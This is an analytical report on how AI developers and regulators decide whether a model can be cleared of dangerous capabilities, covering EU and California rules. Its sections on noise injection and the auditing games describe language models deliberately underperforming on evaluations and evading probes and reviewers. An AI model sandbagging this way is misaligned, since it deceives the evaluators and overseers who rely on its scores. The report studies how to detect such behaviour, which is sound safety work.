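The best-known cases of selective reporting have made models look stronger. In April 2025, Meta promoted Llama 4 Maverick with a leaderboard score from an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version it released to the public. After OpenAI raised some of Astra's published scores in September 2026, some experts wondered whether the company had re-run tests under different conditions to get better numbers (Fortune, 2026). Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that the system card did not give the number of questions in one internal test.

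A company can choose test conditions to lower a score as well as to raise it. But a changed score is weak evidence of intent. For example, OpenAI corrected Astra's results on a set of health questions because it had misconfigured the original tests. An outsider would need a list of every run, including the ones the company left out, to tell a mistake from a deliberate choice.

A safeguard can also mislead outside testers unintentionally. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model and told users whenever this happened. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* pointed out another category of safeguards in the system card that apparently came without this notice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes these as safeguards for frontier language model development, and the company changed how they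 worked within two days of publishing the card. Unlike Volkswagen, which hid its software, Anthropic had disclosed these safeguards. Still, if a safeguard weakens answers without notice, an outsider testing the public product may mistake its effect for a lack of ability.

### Adding noise

Tice and colleagues found an unusual way to expose sandbagging, which is to damage the model slightly. They add small random numbers to its weights and run the test again. Damage should make an ordinary model worse. In a sandbagging model, it sometimes disrupts the underperformance before it disrupts the ability, so the score goes up. They measure this with an improvement ratio:

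φ = m / b

Here b is the score without noise and m is the best score at any noise level. The experiment used 100 noise levels with five sets of random numbers. Because m is the best of several hundred scores, luck alone can push the ratio slightly above 1 for an ordinary model.

On a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, noise raised Mistral-7B's score by about 5% under normal instructions and by 148% when the prompt told it to fail. For Llama-3-8B, the figures were 7% and 18%, which are much harder to tell apart. Across all the experiments, a simple classifier using only this relative change in score identified sandbagging with 96% accuracy.

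Tice and colleagues also tested Mistral Large, a bigger model, without telling it to fail. After reading a note about deployment like the one shown to Claude and o1, it got 66.6% on 30 school mathematics problems. Two of the noisy versions got every problem right, and their reasoning no longer mentioned the note. This is the study's most realistic case, but it is only one case. They don't know whether the method would work on sandbagging that arises during a model's original training, or on harder tasks that noise might disrupt more easily.

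The tester needs permission to alter the weights but doesn't need to see them, so a regulator could use the method on a closed model if the developer cooperated.

### The auditing games

The AI Security Institute ran a tougher trial in 2025 with the research group FAR.AI and a researcher from Anthropic. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. A blue team of similar size had to work out which ones. It had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity, then another 80 in which it could also train the models.

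The red team won both rounds. The blue team correctly classified one model in five in the first round and two in five in the second.

| Model | What it was | Verdict without training | Verdict with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on most tasks | Cleared | Caught |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking exercises | Caught | Cleared |
| Maple | Ordinary, but switched languages while reasoning | Accused | Cleared |
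| Baobab | Ordinary, but overused double negatives | Accused | Accused |
| Yew | A small model padded to look like a larger one | Accused | Accused |

After the first round, the blue team was confident that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. The red team had trained Cedar to imitate a real, weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural. Yew's mistakes were real, but the blue team took them for deception because it expected more from a model of Yew's apparent size. A reviewer of a system card could also miss deliberate underperformance or suspect it where there is none.

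Further training was the blue team's best tool. Training Cedar on a single correct answer raised its scores so much that the team became 96% confident it was sandbagging, up from 25%. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking exercises. The researchers later found that it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points, compared with 13 for the password that unlocked Oak. Training on other tasks did not raise Oak's score, so a developer can't assume that training on harmless questions will reveal what a model is hiding on dangerous ones.

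Ordinary models sometimes improved as well. Training on one correct example raised Baobab's score on difficult science questions by 10 points, and the blue team kept accusing it of sandbagging. Training is therefore better at removing sandbagging than at proving that it happened. This matters less for an exclusion claim, because Fenwick needs to know how well Heron can do, whatever caused the first low score.

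The blue team also used probes, small classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. The probes correctly flagged Cedar, but the team did not trust them enough to act on the result. Baobab's double negatives triggered them, and they missed Oak's sandbagging. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites more recent work in which probes gave different results across models and had trouble with unfamiliar types of deception.

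The researchers tried adding noise after the game. On tasks where Cedar and Oak sandbagged, the best score with noise was on average 9% higher than the original, compared with 4% on tasks where they did not. The researchers had typically seen scores double in models that had merely been told to fail. The method thus seems to work best on that kind of sandbagging, which is the easiest to detect.

One contest between small teams can't establish how often these methods fail in general. The red team could also train its models to deceive, which makes the contest closer to the case of a dishonest developer than to that of a model that sandbags by its own choice. A model that chose to sandbag might reveal this in its reasoning, or it might resist the training that exposed Cedar.

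### How high to set an upper bound

OpenAI lists sandbagging as a research topic in its 2025 framework and gives two possible responses. It can adopt an elicitation method that overcomes the sandbagging, or use a "conservative upper bound" on what the model would have scored without sandbagging. The framework does not explain how to calculate the bound.

OpenAI already adjusts for refusals by counting each one as a correct answer. On a 60-question test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, this raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, past the 80% mark that OpenAI uses as a warning sign. OpenAI can't make the same adjustment for deliberate wrong answers, because they look like any other wrong answers, and counting all wrong answers as correct would give every model a score of 100%.

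A developer could instead estimate how many questions the model gets wrong on purpose. Suppose that Heron answers 40 of Fenwick's 100 biology questions correctly, refuses 10 and gets 50 wrong. Fenwick then takes 50 harmless questions that Heron has answered correctly and adds a note labelling them as a test for danger. Heron now misses 10 of them, or 20%, although it missed none when they were repeated without the note. If it also deliberately missed 20% of the biology questions it could answer, it could answer about 50 of the 90 it attempted (40 ÷ 0.8). Assuming that it could also answer the 10 it refused raises the estimate to 60%.

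That is a best estimate, not yet an upper bound. With 10 misses in 50 questions, the true rate of hiding could plausibly be as high as 34%, which would put the bound at about 70%. If Heron becomes dangerous at 65%, Fenwick would clear it if it used the estimate but not if it used the bound. Even 70% could be too low if Heron hides more on questions that are really dangerous than on harmless ones with a label.

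Another option is to train the model on correct answers and use its score afterwards, with a margin for what the training may have missed. In the auditing games, this training always raised Cedar's score above the one it got with its password, so the new score would have been a safe upper bound. The bound would be less reliable if Fenwick had no good examples of the task to train on, or if the model resisted the training. If Fenwick can't justify a bound below the danger level by either method, it can't use Heron's low score to rule out the hazard.

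## Who must prove what, and how surely

Fenwick estimated that Heron could answer 60% of the biology questions, but the true figure could plausibly have been as high as 70%, and Heron would be dangerous at 65%. Fenwick has therefore shown neither that Heron is dangerous nor that it is safe. If Fenwick has to decide now, the outcome depends on the burden of proof, the rule for who must produce evidence and what happens if the evidence is inconclusive.

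### Three default rules

A safety policy can set the default in any of these ways:

- Safeguards apply once someone has shown that the model is dangerous.
- Safeguards apply unless the developer has ruled the danger out, meaning that it has positive evidence that the model is below the threshold.
- Safeguards apply unless an outsider, such as a regulator, accepts that the developer has ruled the danger out.

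If a developer needs safeguards only once its model is proven dangerous, Fenwick can release Heron without them. Fenwick also has little reason to test further, because another test could only add to its costs.

If Fenwick has to rule out the danger and reads its own results strictly, Heron gets the safeguards. But Fenwick could decide that a best estimate below 65% is good enough, and nobody could overrule it. If an outsider has to agree, they can point to the upper bound of 70%, and the safeguards stay until Fenwick produces better evidence.

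The choice of rule matters for models that score near the threshold and for models nobody has tested, but not for a model that scores 5% or 95% on a test everyone trusts. Laws can also set a default, for instance by presuming that certain models are dangerous until the developer shows otherwise.

### How small a chance is small enough

No test makes a developer certain, so "ruled out" has to mean that the remaining chance of danger is small enough to accept. A simple calculation gives an idea of how small. Let p be the probability that the model has the dangerous capability, and L the loss to expect if it does and has no safeguards. The safeguards cost c and prevent a share r of that loss. On average they save prL, so they are worth having when prL is greater than c, or:

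p > c / (rL)

Suppose that safeguards for Heron would cost $20 million. If Heron has the capability, the expected loss without them is $10 billion (for example, a 5% chance of a $200 billion disaster), and the safeguards would prevent half of it. They break even if the probability that Heron has the capability is $20 million divided by $5 billion, or 0.4%. Fenwick should add them unless it is at least 99.6% sure that Heron lacks the capability.

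These figures are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. If the expected loss were only $100 million, the break-even probability would be 40%, and Fenwick could reasonably release a model it strongly suspected of having the capability.

The same calculation shows why a developer may be the wrong judge. If Fenwick expected to bear only 1% of the $10 billion loss, through lawsuits and lost customers, its own loss would be $100 million. Safeguards would then be worth their cost to the company only if the chance of danger were above 40%. That threshold is a hundred times as high as the public's, even if both agree on every fact about Heron.

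Nobody has reliable figures to put into the formula. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) warned that methods for assessing the risks of general-purpose AI were too new for good quantitative analysis. The formula still helps show what people disagree about. Someone who objects to safeguards on Heron must think that the capability is very unlikely, that the harm would be smaller, or that the safeguards cost too much or wouldn't work.

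### What a test adds

Suppose that before any testing, Fenwick puts the chance that Heron has the capability at 20%. Its test clears every model that lacks the capability, but it also clears 30% of the models that have it, perhaps because of weak prompts or sandbagging. The test clears Heron.

Out of 1,000 models like Heron, 200 would have the capability, and the test would miss it in 60 of them. The test would also clear the 800 harmless models, so 60 of the 860 cleared models, or 7%, would be dangerous. Without the test, Fenwick would face a 20% chance that Heron is dangerous. A clear result lowers that to 7%, which is still about 17 times the break-even figure of 0.4%.

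To get below 0.4%, Fenwick would need a test that misses fewer than about 1.6% of dangerous models. It could check this by running the test on models it knows are capable, such as models with an ability hidden behind a password. But by the same formula that applies to a run of failed attempts, the test would have to catch 186 such models in a row. Combining several mediocre tests would be easier. Four tests that each miss 30% of dangerous models would together miss only 0.8% if their errors were independent, though tests that share the same weak prompts would tend to miss the same models.

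The starting probability matters as much as the test. Heron Mini is a small imitation of Heron, and if Heron had turned out to be far below the threshold, Fenwick might put the chance that Heron Mini is dangerous at 1%. The same mediocre test would then bring it down to 0.3%, which is low enough. So a mediocre test can be enough to clear a plainly weak model, even though a much better test may not be enough to clear a model near the threshold. Fenwick would still have to justify the 1%, because a developer free to choose any starting probability could clear any model.

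These percentages are not success rates. If Heron failed 299 times in a row, that would suggest it succeeds less than 1% of the time under the test conditions, but not that the chance it has the capability is below 1%.

### Claude Opus 4

Developers who are unsure whether a model has a dangerous capability tend to say that they "cannot rule out" the capability, and usually don't publish a probability. Anthropic did this when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy at the time, as Anthropic described it, required stronger safeguards if a model reached a threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic therefore had to strengthen its safeguards while it was still unsure whether the model could help people with basic technical training make biological and other weapons of mass destruction.

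Anthropic distinguishes tests that can rule a capability out from tests that can rule it in. Rule-out tests are easier to run, and a model that fails one is shown to be below the threshold. Rule-in tests are harder and often involve experiments with people. In one, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4, without its safeguards, scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. In two other tests, models worked through long virology tasks by themselves.

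| Test | Would suggest the model is safe | Would suggest it is dangerous | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in weapon plans | 2.8 times or less | 5 times or more | 1.70 times | 2.53 times |
| First virology task | Below 50% | Above 80% | 55% | 83% |
| Second virology task | Below 50% | Above 80% | 63.5% | 72% |

Anthropic ruled out the danger for Sonnet 4 but not for Opus 4, and neither decision followed from the scores alone. Opus 4 was inside the safe range in the planning experiment, but Anthropic considered the result too close to the limit, which was sensible with such small groups. If the internet-only group's true average had been 22% instead of 25%, the improvement would have been 2.86 times, just over the limit. Sonnet 4 was in the uncertain range on both virology tasks, but Anthropic cleared it, partly because outside experts found it clearly weaker than Opus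 4.

Some of the evidence on Opus 4 was reassuring. Every participant in the planning experiment made critical errors, and the model beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, short of the 27 that would have caused concern. But Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that some outside testers found the model qualitatively different from any they had tested before. Ho and Berg, writing for the research group Epoch AI, asked how Anthropic had reached its conclusion. The published scores only partly answer that question, because the company also weighed expert opinion and kept some sensitive results private.

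The new safeguards included separate AI models that read questions and answers as they appeared and blocked a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic expected these filters to block some legitimate questions and moderately increase computing costs. It also paid outsiders to find ways around them. Anthropic protected the model's weights with more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems.

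According to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said that when in doubt, the company wanted to "bias towards caution." Anthropic said it might remove the safeguards if further study cleared the model. It now treats newer models as having the capability, and in its 2026 policy it promises to maintain or improve those protections.

### ChatGPT agent

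Two months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI treated it as having High capability in biology, although the company had no "definitive evidence" that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI presented this as a precaution it chose to take, whereas Anthropic's policy had required Anthropic to act on its doubts.

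The test results were mixed. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models at troubleshooting virology experiments. On questions that required a thorough search of the scientific literature, it answered four out of ten correctly, while OpenAI's o3 averaged 1.5. Seven experts each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse dangerous requests. They thought it could greatly help people with laboratory experience, but that its mistakes could still waste months of a semi-experienced user's work and thousands of dollars.

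OpenAI was cautious mainly because its previous models had already been close to the threshold. Each improvement since then looked minor, but OpenAI believed that such improvements could together take a model over the threshold. The same problem led Anthropic to measure changes from its last full assessment.

The safeguards included training the model to refuse, automatic monitoring, and action against suspicious accounts. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, quoted by Fortune (2025), said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the product without such protections. OpenAI gave the same precautionary rating to GPT-5 and, in February 2026, to GPT-5.3-Codex for cybersecurity.

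### Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra. A model reaches that threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI based its announcement on early test results and expert opinion that were only a few days old, and published it the day after reaching its conclusion.

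The stricter controls that followed included isolated test environments and limits on the model's access to networks and tools. Meanwhile, OpenAI kept testing Astra, which scored 100% on a public test of writing attacks for known software flaws, but the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, all made public between June and August. Astra did much better than its predecessor, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system.

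By September 1, OpenAI was satisfied that Astra was over the threshold. If it had waited for that proof, it would have worked on a Critical model for another 25 days with only the controls it had adopted after the Hugging Face break-in.

Astra is good evidence for acting before there is proof, but in all three cases the developer admitted its doubts. If a company persuaded itself to dismiss similar results, outsiders would see only a statement that the model was below the threshold. OpenAI planned to have government agencies and safety organizations test Astra, but under its framework the company still made the decision.

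### Anthropic's AI research threshold

Evaluators can score the tasks in biology and hacking tests, but Anthropic has had more trouble with a threshold for AI research. The concern is that a model able to do this research by itself could speed up AI progress so much that safety work falls behind. In 2025, a model would have met the threshold if it could do the whole job of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic.

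Anthropic tested Opus 4 on two sets of research tasks and surveyed its staff. The model improved sharply on some tasks, such as making one type of code run about 74 times faster, compared with 16 times for an earlier model. But it scored well below the threshold on most of the tests, and every researcher surveyed agreed that it could not do an entry-level researcher's job. Together, these results let Anthropic easily rule the capability out.

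In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but said that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than it would like. The 2025 method suggests a reason. Once a model does well on self-contained research tasks, its scores are weak evidence of whether it could do a job, and the company has to rely more on what its staff think. Those employees know the work best, but their employer would face the consequences of a positive finding.

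Anthropic responded by making less depend on whether a model had crossed the threshold. If a model did cross it, the policy required a written case identifying the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explaining how the company had reduced them. Anthropic had also promised sabotage risk reports, which cover similar topics, for frontier models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not they crossed the threshold. For Opus 4.6, it therefore published an analysis of what the model might do if it were misaligned, as well as a disputable judgment on whether it could replace a junior researcher.

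The promise was still limited to frontier models. Anthropic first wrote in the system card for Opus 4.6 that it covered "all future models" above that level, then corrected this to "all future frontier models" to match its original commitment. A developer can avoid this kind of report by arguing that its model is not a frontier model.

### What counts as a strong argument

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect later that month, changed both the threshold and the standard of proof. Under the current text, a model reaches the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Doubling means two years' normal progress in one, so if effective compute normally grew ninefold in a year, it would have to grow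 81-fold.

This is a far higher bar than replacing one junior researcher, so models are easier to rule out. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 was not close to substituting for its research staff. The company has revised the definition twice since February and admits that the threshold has been hard to define. Under the July revision, a model does not cross the threshold merely because progress would have been much slower without it. If other causes were slowing AI research, a model could be doing much of that research while the overall pace stayed the same.

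The policy partly makes up for this with a separate threshold for sabotage. It applies once it is "plausible" that widely used AI systems could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic says a developer should then make a "strong argument" that the systems won't do this. The argument can be simple at first and rest mostly on what the models cannot do. As the danger becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects the argument to need other support, such as monitoring and evidence about how the models behave.

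Anthropic had already replaced fixed tests in 2024 with a requirement for a positive case that a model was far enough from the thresholds. It explained that fixed tests could miss new dangers or raise false alarms. But someone must judge such a case, and at Anthropic the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a Risk Report is adequate. Outside review is mandatory only if a report covers a model over the research threshold and leaves out important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it.

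thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that a company can always convince itself if the decision matters enough to it. "They decide what is a good argument," he writes. He also concedes that a government with the power to veto any model could abuse it. Anthropic itself says that third parties should ideally decide which developers must make these arguments and whether the arguments are good enough. Until they do, a "strong argument" is a version of the rule under which the developer rules out the danger to its own satisfaction.

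### The case for putting the burden on developers

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that regulators list the kinds of catastrophe they care about and set a maximum acceptable risk for each. Companies developing high-risk AI would then have to show that their risks were below those limits. Without that evidence, they could not go ahead, even if nobody had shown that their systems were dangerous.

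The proposal follows practice in other industries. Designers of American nuclear reactors must show that they expect damage to the core less than once in 10,000 years, and nobody has to prove first that a particular design will melt down. Wasil and colleagues also quote the physicist Richard Feynman, who warned after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger that a fault which has not yet caused a disaster may still cause one next time, unless engineers completely understand it. By the same reasoning, a developer should not treat a year without a known AI-assisted attack as proof that its model can't assist one.

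Putting the burden of proof on the developer also makes practical sense, because the developer has the model, the training records and the full test results, while outsiders usually have only a system card. If critics had to prove danger, a developer could keep them from doing so by publishing less.

Wasil and colleagues suggest, as an illustration, a limit of 1 in 100,000 on the chance of a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons. If a model with the capability but no safeguards had a 5% chance of leading to such a disaster, Fenwick could release Heron without safeguards only if the chance that Heron had the capability was below 0.02%. That is 20 times stricter than the break-even figure, and no existing test could establish a chance that low for a model near the threshold. The comparison with nuclear power is weakest here, because engineers can estimate how often pumps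 and valves fail, and nobody has similar data for AI. Wasil and colleagues would answer that poor understanding of a system is itself a source of risk.

### Proving a negative

Nobody can strictly prove that a model lacks an ability, since someone may always find a better prompt. This is a common objection, but a regulator can ask developers to show that the risk is low enough instead. Ordinary evidence may be enough for a weak model such as Heron Mini, but it often won't be for a model near the threshold. The developer can then add safeguards and argue that they are adequate. Wasil and colleagues would accept several kinds of evidence besides test scores, including what researchers can learn from a model's internal workings and how well the company protects its weights.

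The objection is stronger if no adequate safeguards exist, because a developer that cannot rule out the danger may then have to stop, perhaps over a capability that the model doesn't have. Whether that is acceptable depends on the size of the possible harm, and no rule about evidence can settle it.

### What caution costs

Safeguards added on suspicion also affect people who have done nothing wrong. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, more than 95% of sessions never triggered the filters that switch users to a weaker model, according to company figures quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. But the filters seemed quite sensitive, and the newsletter found they could frustrate users. The newsletter was more critical of the safeguards on AI development, which Anthropic added while still uncertain how severe the risk was.

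The decision rule already counts these burdens in c, and a developer can reduce them. The filters on Opus 4 covered a narrow set of topics, and Anthropic exempted organizations it had checked. Anthropic could also withdraw the protections if later tests showed that the model didn't need them. Leaving out protections that a model does need is a harder mistake to correct, especially once a developer has published the model's weights.

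A more serious problem is that one company's caution could make the world less safe. Anthropic argues that this may happen if the company pauses while less careful rivals carry on and set the pace. It therefore commits to delaying a model over the research threshold until it has a strong argument, but only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead. This concern is a reason to apply the same burden of proof to every leading developer, as Wasil and colleagues propose. It is a weaker reason for a company to relax its standards on its own, since each of its rivals could make the same argument.

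### Small developers

A large company can spread the cost of safety specialists over many products, while a start-up might have to hire them for a single product. If every developer had to prove that its models were safe, some small companies would give up on harmless products, and the largest companies would face less competition.

Wasil and colleagues limit their proposal to highly capable systems that could threaten society as a whole, which would leave out most small developers. Those near the boundary could start with cheap tests, and ordinary evidence should clear a model whose starting probability of danger is low. But a company's size is a poor guide to that probability. A start-up with ten employees could have built Heron Bio, and a virus designed with the model's help would be just as dangerous. If the start-up can't afford to show that the model is safe, a regulator could pay for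 the tests or share its specialists instead of lowering the standard.

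## What laws and codes require of a developer claiming an exemption

When Fenwick decides that a hazard does not apply to Heron, it may also have to comply with a law, since both the EU and California regulate such decisions. In the EU, the developer of a very large model has to persuade a public authority that the strictest rules should not apply to it. California requires a large developer to write and publish its own rules, then follow them.

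### The EU's presumption of risk

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning a risk of widespread harm in the EU that comes with the capabilities of the most advanced models. Providers, the companies that put these models on the market, must evaluate them, reduce the risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

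The European Commission's *Article 52* page sets out how a provider can contest the presumption. The provider must notify the Commission, the EU's executive body, within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. With the notification, it may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. The Commission decides, and it must reject arguments that fall short, so inconclusive evidence counts against the provider.

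The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that a provider should use actual or forecast benchmark results to show that its model does not match the most advanced models. They also strongly advise providers to describe whatever affects the model's capability, such as its size, training data and likely tools. The Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the computing threshold. To succeed, the provider's arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

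Suppose Fenwick trained Heron with 2 × 10²⁵ operations. It could argue that Heron is only just over the threshold and scores well below the leading models, but not that Heron's filters block dangerous questions. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to leave a model out of the class. This makes the procedure similar to an inability argument, which also cannot rely on safeguards.

The Commission expects providers to estimate their computing power before the main training run, so a notification may be due before the model exists, when Fenwick could offer only forecasts.

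If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it must first send the provider a draft of its decision and let the provider respond. Filing arguments does not suspend the provider's duties, which begin when the model meets the condition for the class. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or if the information it gave turns out to have been seriously incomplete or misleading. The Commission can also put a model in the class on its own initiative, and the provider must then wait at least six months before asking the Commission to reconsider.

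### What the EU test can miss

The test compares a model with the most advanced models of its time, so the result can change even when the model does not. If competitors release much stronger models next year, Fenwick's case for excluding Heron will improve, even if Heron can still help a novice make a pathogen. The Commission's power to designate models partly addresses this problem, since the Commission can consider a model's impact as well as its capabilities.

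There is also no agreed way to measure which models are the most advanced. One study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, prepared for the Commission, proposes combining scores from many benchmarks into a single measure of capability. That would help rank general-purpose models, but it can hide a dangerous capability in one area.

These rules would probably not apply at all to Heron Bio, the model of genetic sequences. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. It excludes models that do only a narrow set of tasks, such as forecasting the weather, even if they took far more operations to train.

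Fine-tuning leaves another gap. If Fenwick develops Heron further, the Commission considers the result part of the same model, and Fenwick's duties continue. Another company that modifies Heron normally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original computing power, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines. Training Heron on virology papers would take far less, so a company that did this would not normally become a provider.

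The computing threshold can also cover too many models. A 2025 statement on the website artificialintelligenceact.eu cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years, and called for a fast and reliable way to contest the presumption. A faster procedure would reduce the burden on providers of harmless models but leave the Commission less time to check providers' claims.

### Which hazards the Code lets a provider set aside

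A provider whose model is in the class can follow the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to show that it is meeting its duties. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of the Code's safety and security chapter. Signing is voluntary, but Orrick notes that providers who don't sign can expect more requests for information.

Every signatory must assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
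- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

A signatory may conclude that its model poses little danger in one of these areas, but only after gathering evidence, testing the model and estimating the risk. These areas include persuasion and nuclear weapons, two hazards that companies have dropped or downgraded in their own policies.

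The provider can set aside any other hazard if it finds that the risk is not systemic. It first lists risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, then assesses whether each one is systemic. A systemic risk must be specific to highly capable models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Fenwick might set aside the risk that Heron gives bad tax advice, because much weaker models do that too.

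The provider describes this process in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must also justify its account of the risks it identified. The Code doesn't explicitly require a separate reason for each risk the provider considered and rejected, but the provider must keep track of its key decisions in case the AI Office asks for them.

Samwald and colleagues addressed the elicitation gap in the Code. Testers must at least match the efforts of the attackers they are worried about and use techniques that minimize the risk of sandbagging. The provider must add a safety margin for abilities its tests may have missed and send the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The Code gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations, whereas Apollo had three days to test Astra.

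### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The Code's main exemption is for a model that resembles one the provider has already shown to be safe. The older model, called the safe reference model, must have completed the full assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office must have its report. The provider must also know the older model well and have no other reason to doubt its safety.

The new model then has to meet three conditions for the risk in question. First, the provider must not be able to reasonably foresee a materially different way for the model to cause harm. Second, the model's scores on relevant, up-to-date quick tests must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. Third, the new model must have no known differences, such as in its tools or safeguards, that could be expected to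 materially raise the risk. If the provider is unsure about the scores or the differences, it has to allow a wide enough margin.

| Duty | Ordinary rule | Similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators test the model | Required, unless the provider searches and finds none qualified | Not required |
| Outside evaluators get free access after release | Required | Not required |
| The provider updates its report every six months | Required for its most capable models | Not required if the model qualifies on every identified risk |
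| The provider publishes a summary of its report | Required where needed to assess or reduce risk | Not required |

A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together. If the company can show that Opus is safe and gives Sonnet and Haiku similar safeguards, it has very little extra work to do on those two.

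These conditions are stricter than OpenAI's default for distilled models, which can leave a small model untested. Under the Code, Fenwick would have to run at least the quick tests on Heron Mini and explain to the AI Office how the model met each condition. If Fenwick had trained Heron Mini on virology papers, that known difference could disqualify it. If Fenwick later gave the model tools that materially changed what it could do, Fenwick would have to reassess the risks before releasing the change.

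The public would see less of this than the AI Office, because the exemption also removes the duty to publish a summary. Outsiders may therefore be unable to check the similarity claim, and the developer can claim the exemption without having an outside evaluator test the model.

Any model on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can serve as a reference model without having gone through the full assessment. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had launched without a system card three months earlier, could qualify if it met the other conditions. If a reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

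A separate exemption, based on marginal risk, frees a provider from the Code's security rules for a model that is less capable than at least one model with public weights. Presumably, thieves would gain little by stealing such a model. But the Code does not require the open model to be better at the task an attacker cares about, and the exemption covers more models each time someone releases a more capable open model.

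### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

Three weeks later, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) says that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. More than 30 providers got requests, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026), and a provider that answers with half-truths can be fined. A provider could therefore be fined for repeating a false exclusion claim when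 the AI Office asks about it.

In September, a Commission spokesman said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By late November, the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter from civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament. The signatories point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

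No Article 52 rebuttal or Commission decision on one appears to be public. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but Article 52 does not require it to publish providers' arguments or its reasons for accepting them. The only public sign of a successful rebuttal might be that the model is not on the list.

It is also unclear how far the Act covers unreleased models. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) points out that the Act's definition excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. A company whose internal model attacked someone else's computers could therefore argue that its duties had not yet begun. The Commission takes the broader view that a model's lifecycle begins with its main training run, but Orrick found little in the guidelines about duties during development.

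### California enforces a company's own rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The count includes operations used in later fine-tuning and other substantial changes. The main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that train such models and, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

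A large frontier developer must publish a framework explaining how it deals with catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The framework must describe the company's capability thresholds, how it checks whether a model has reached them, and what safeguards follow. The company sets these thresholds itself, but once it has published the framework, it is legally required to follow it.

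When the company releases a new frontier model, it must also summarize the risk assessments it carried out under its framework. If the framework did not require an assessment, it may have nothing to summarize.

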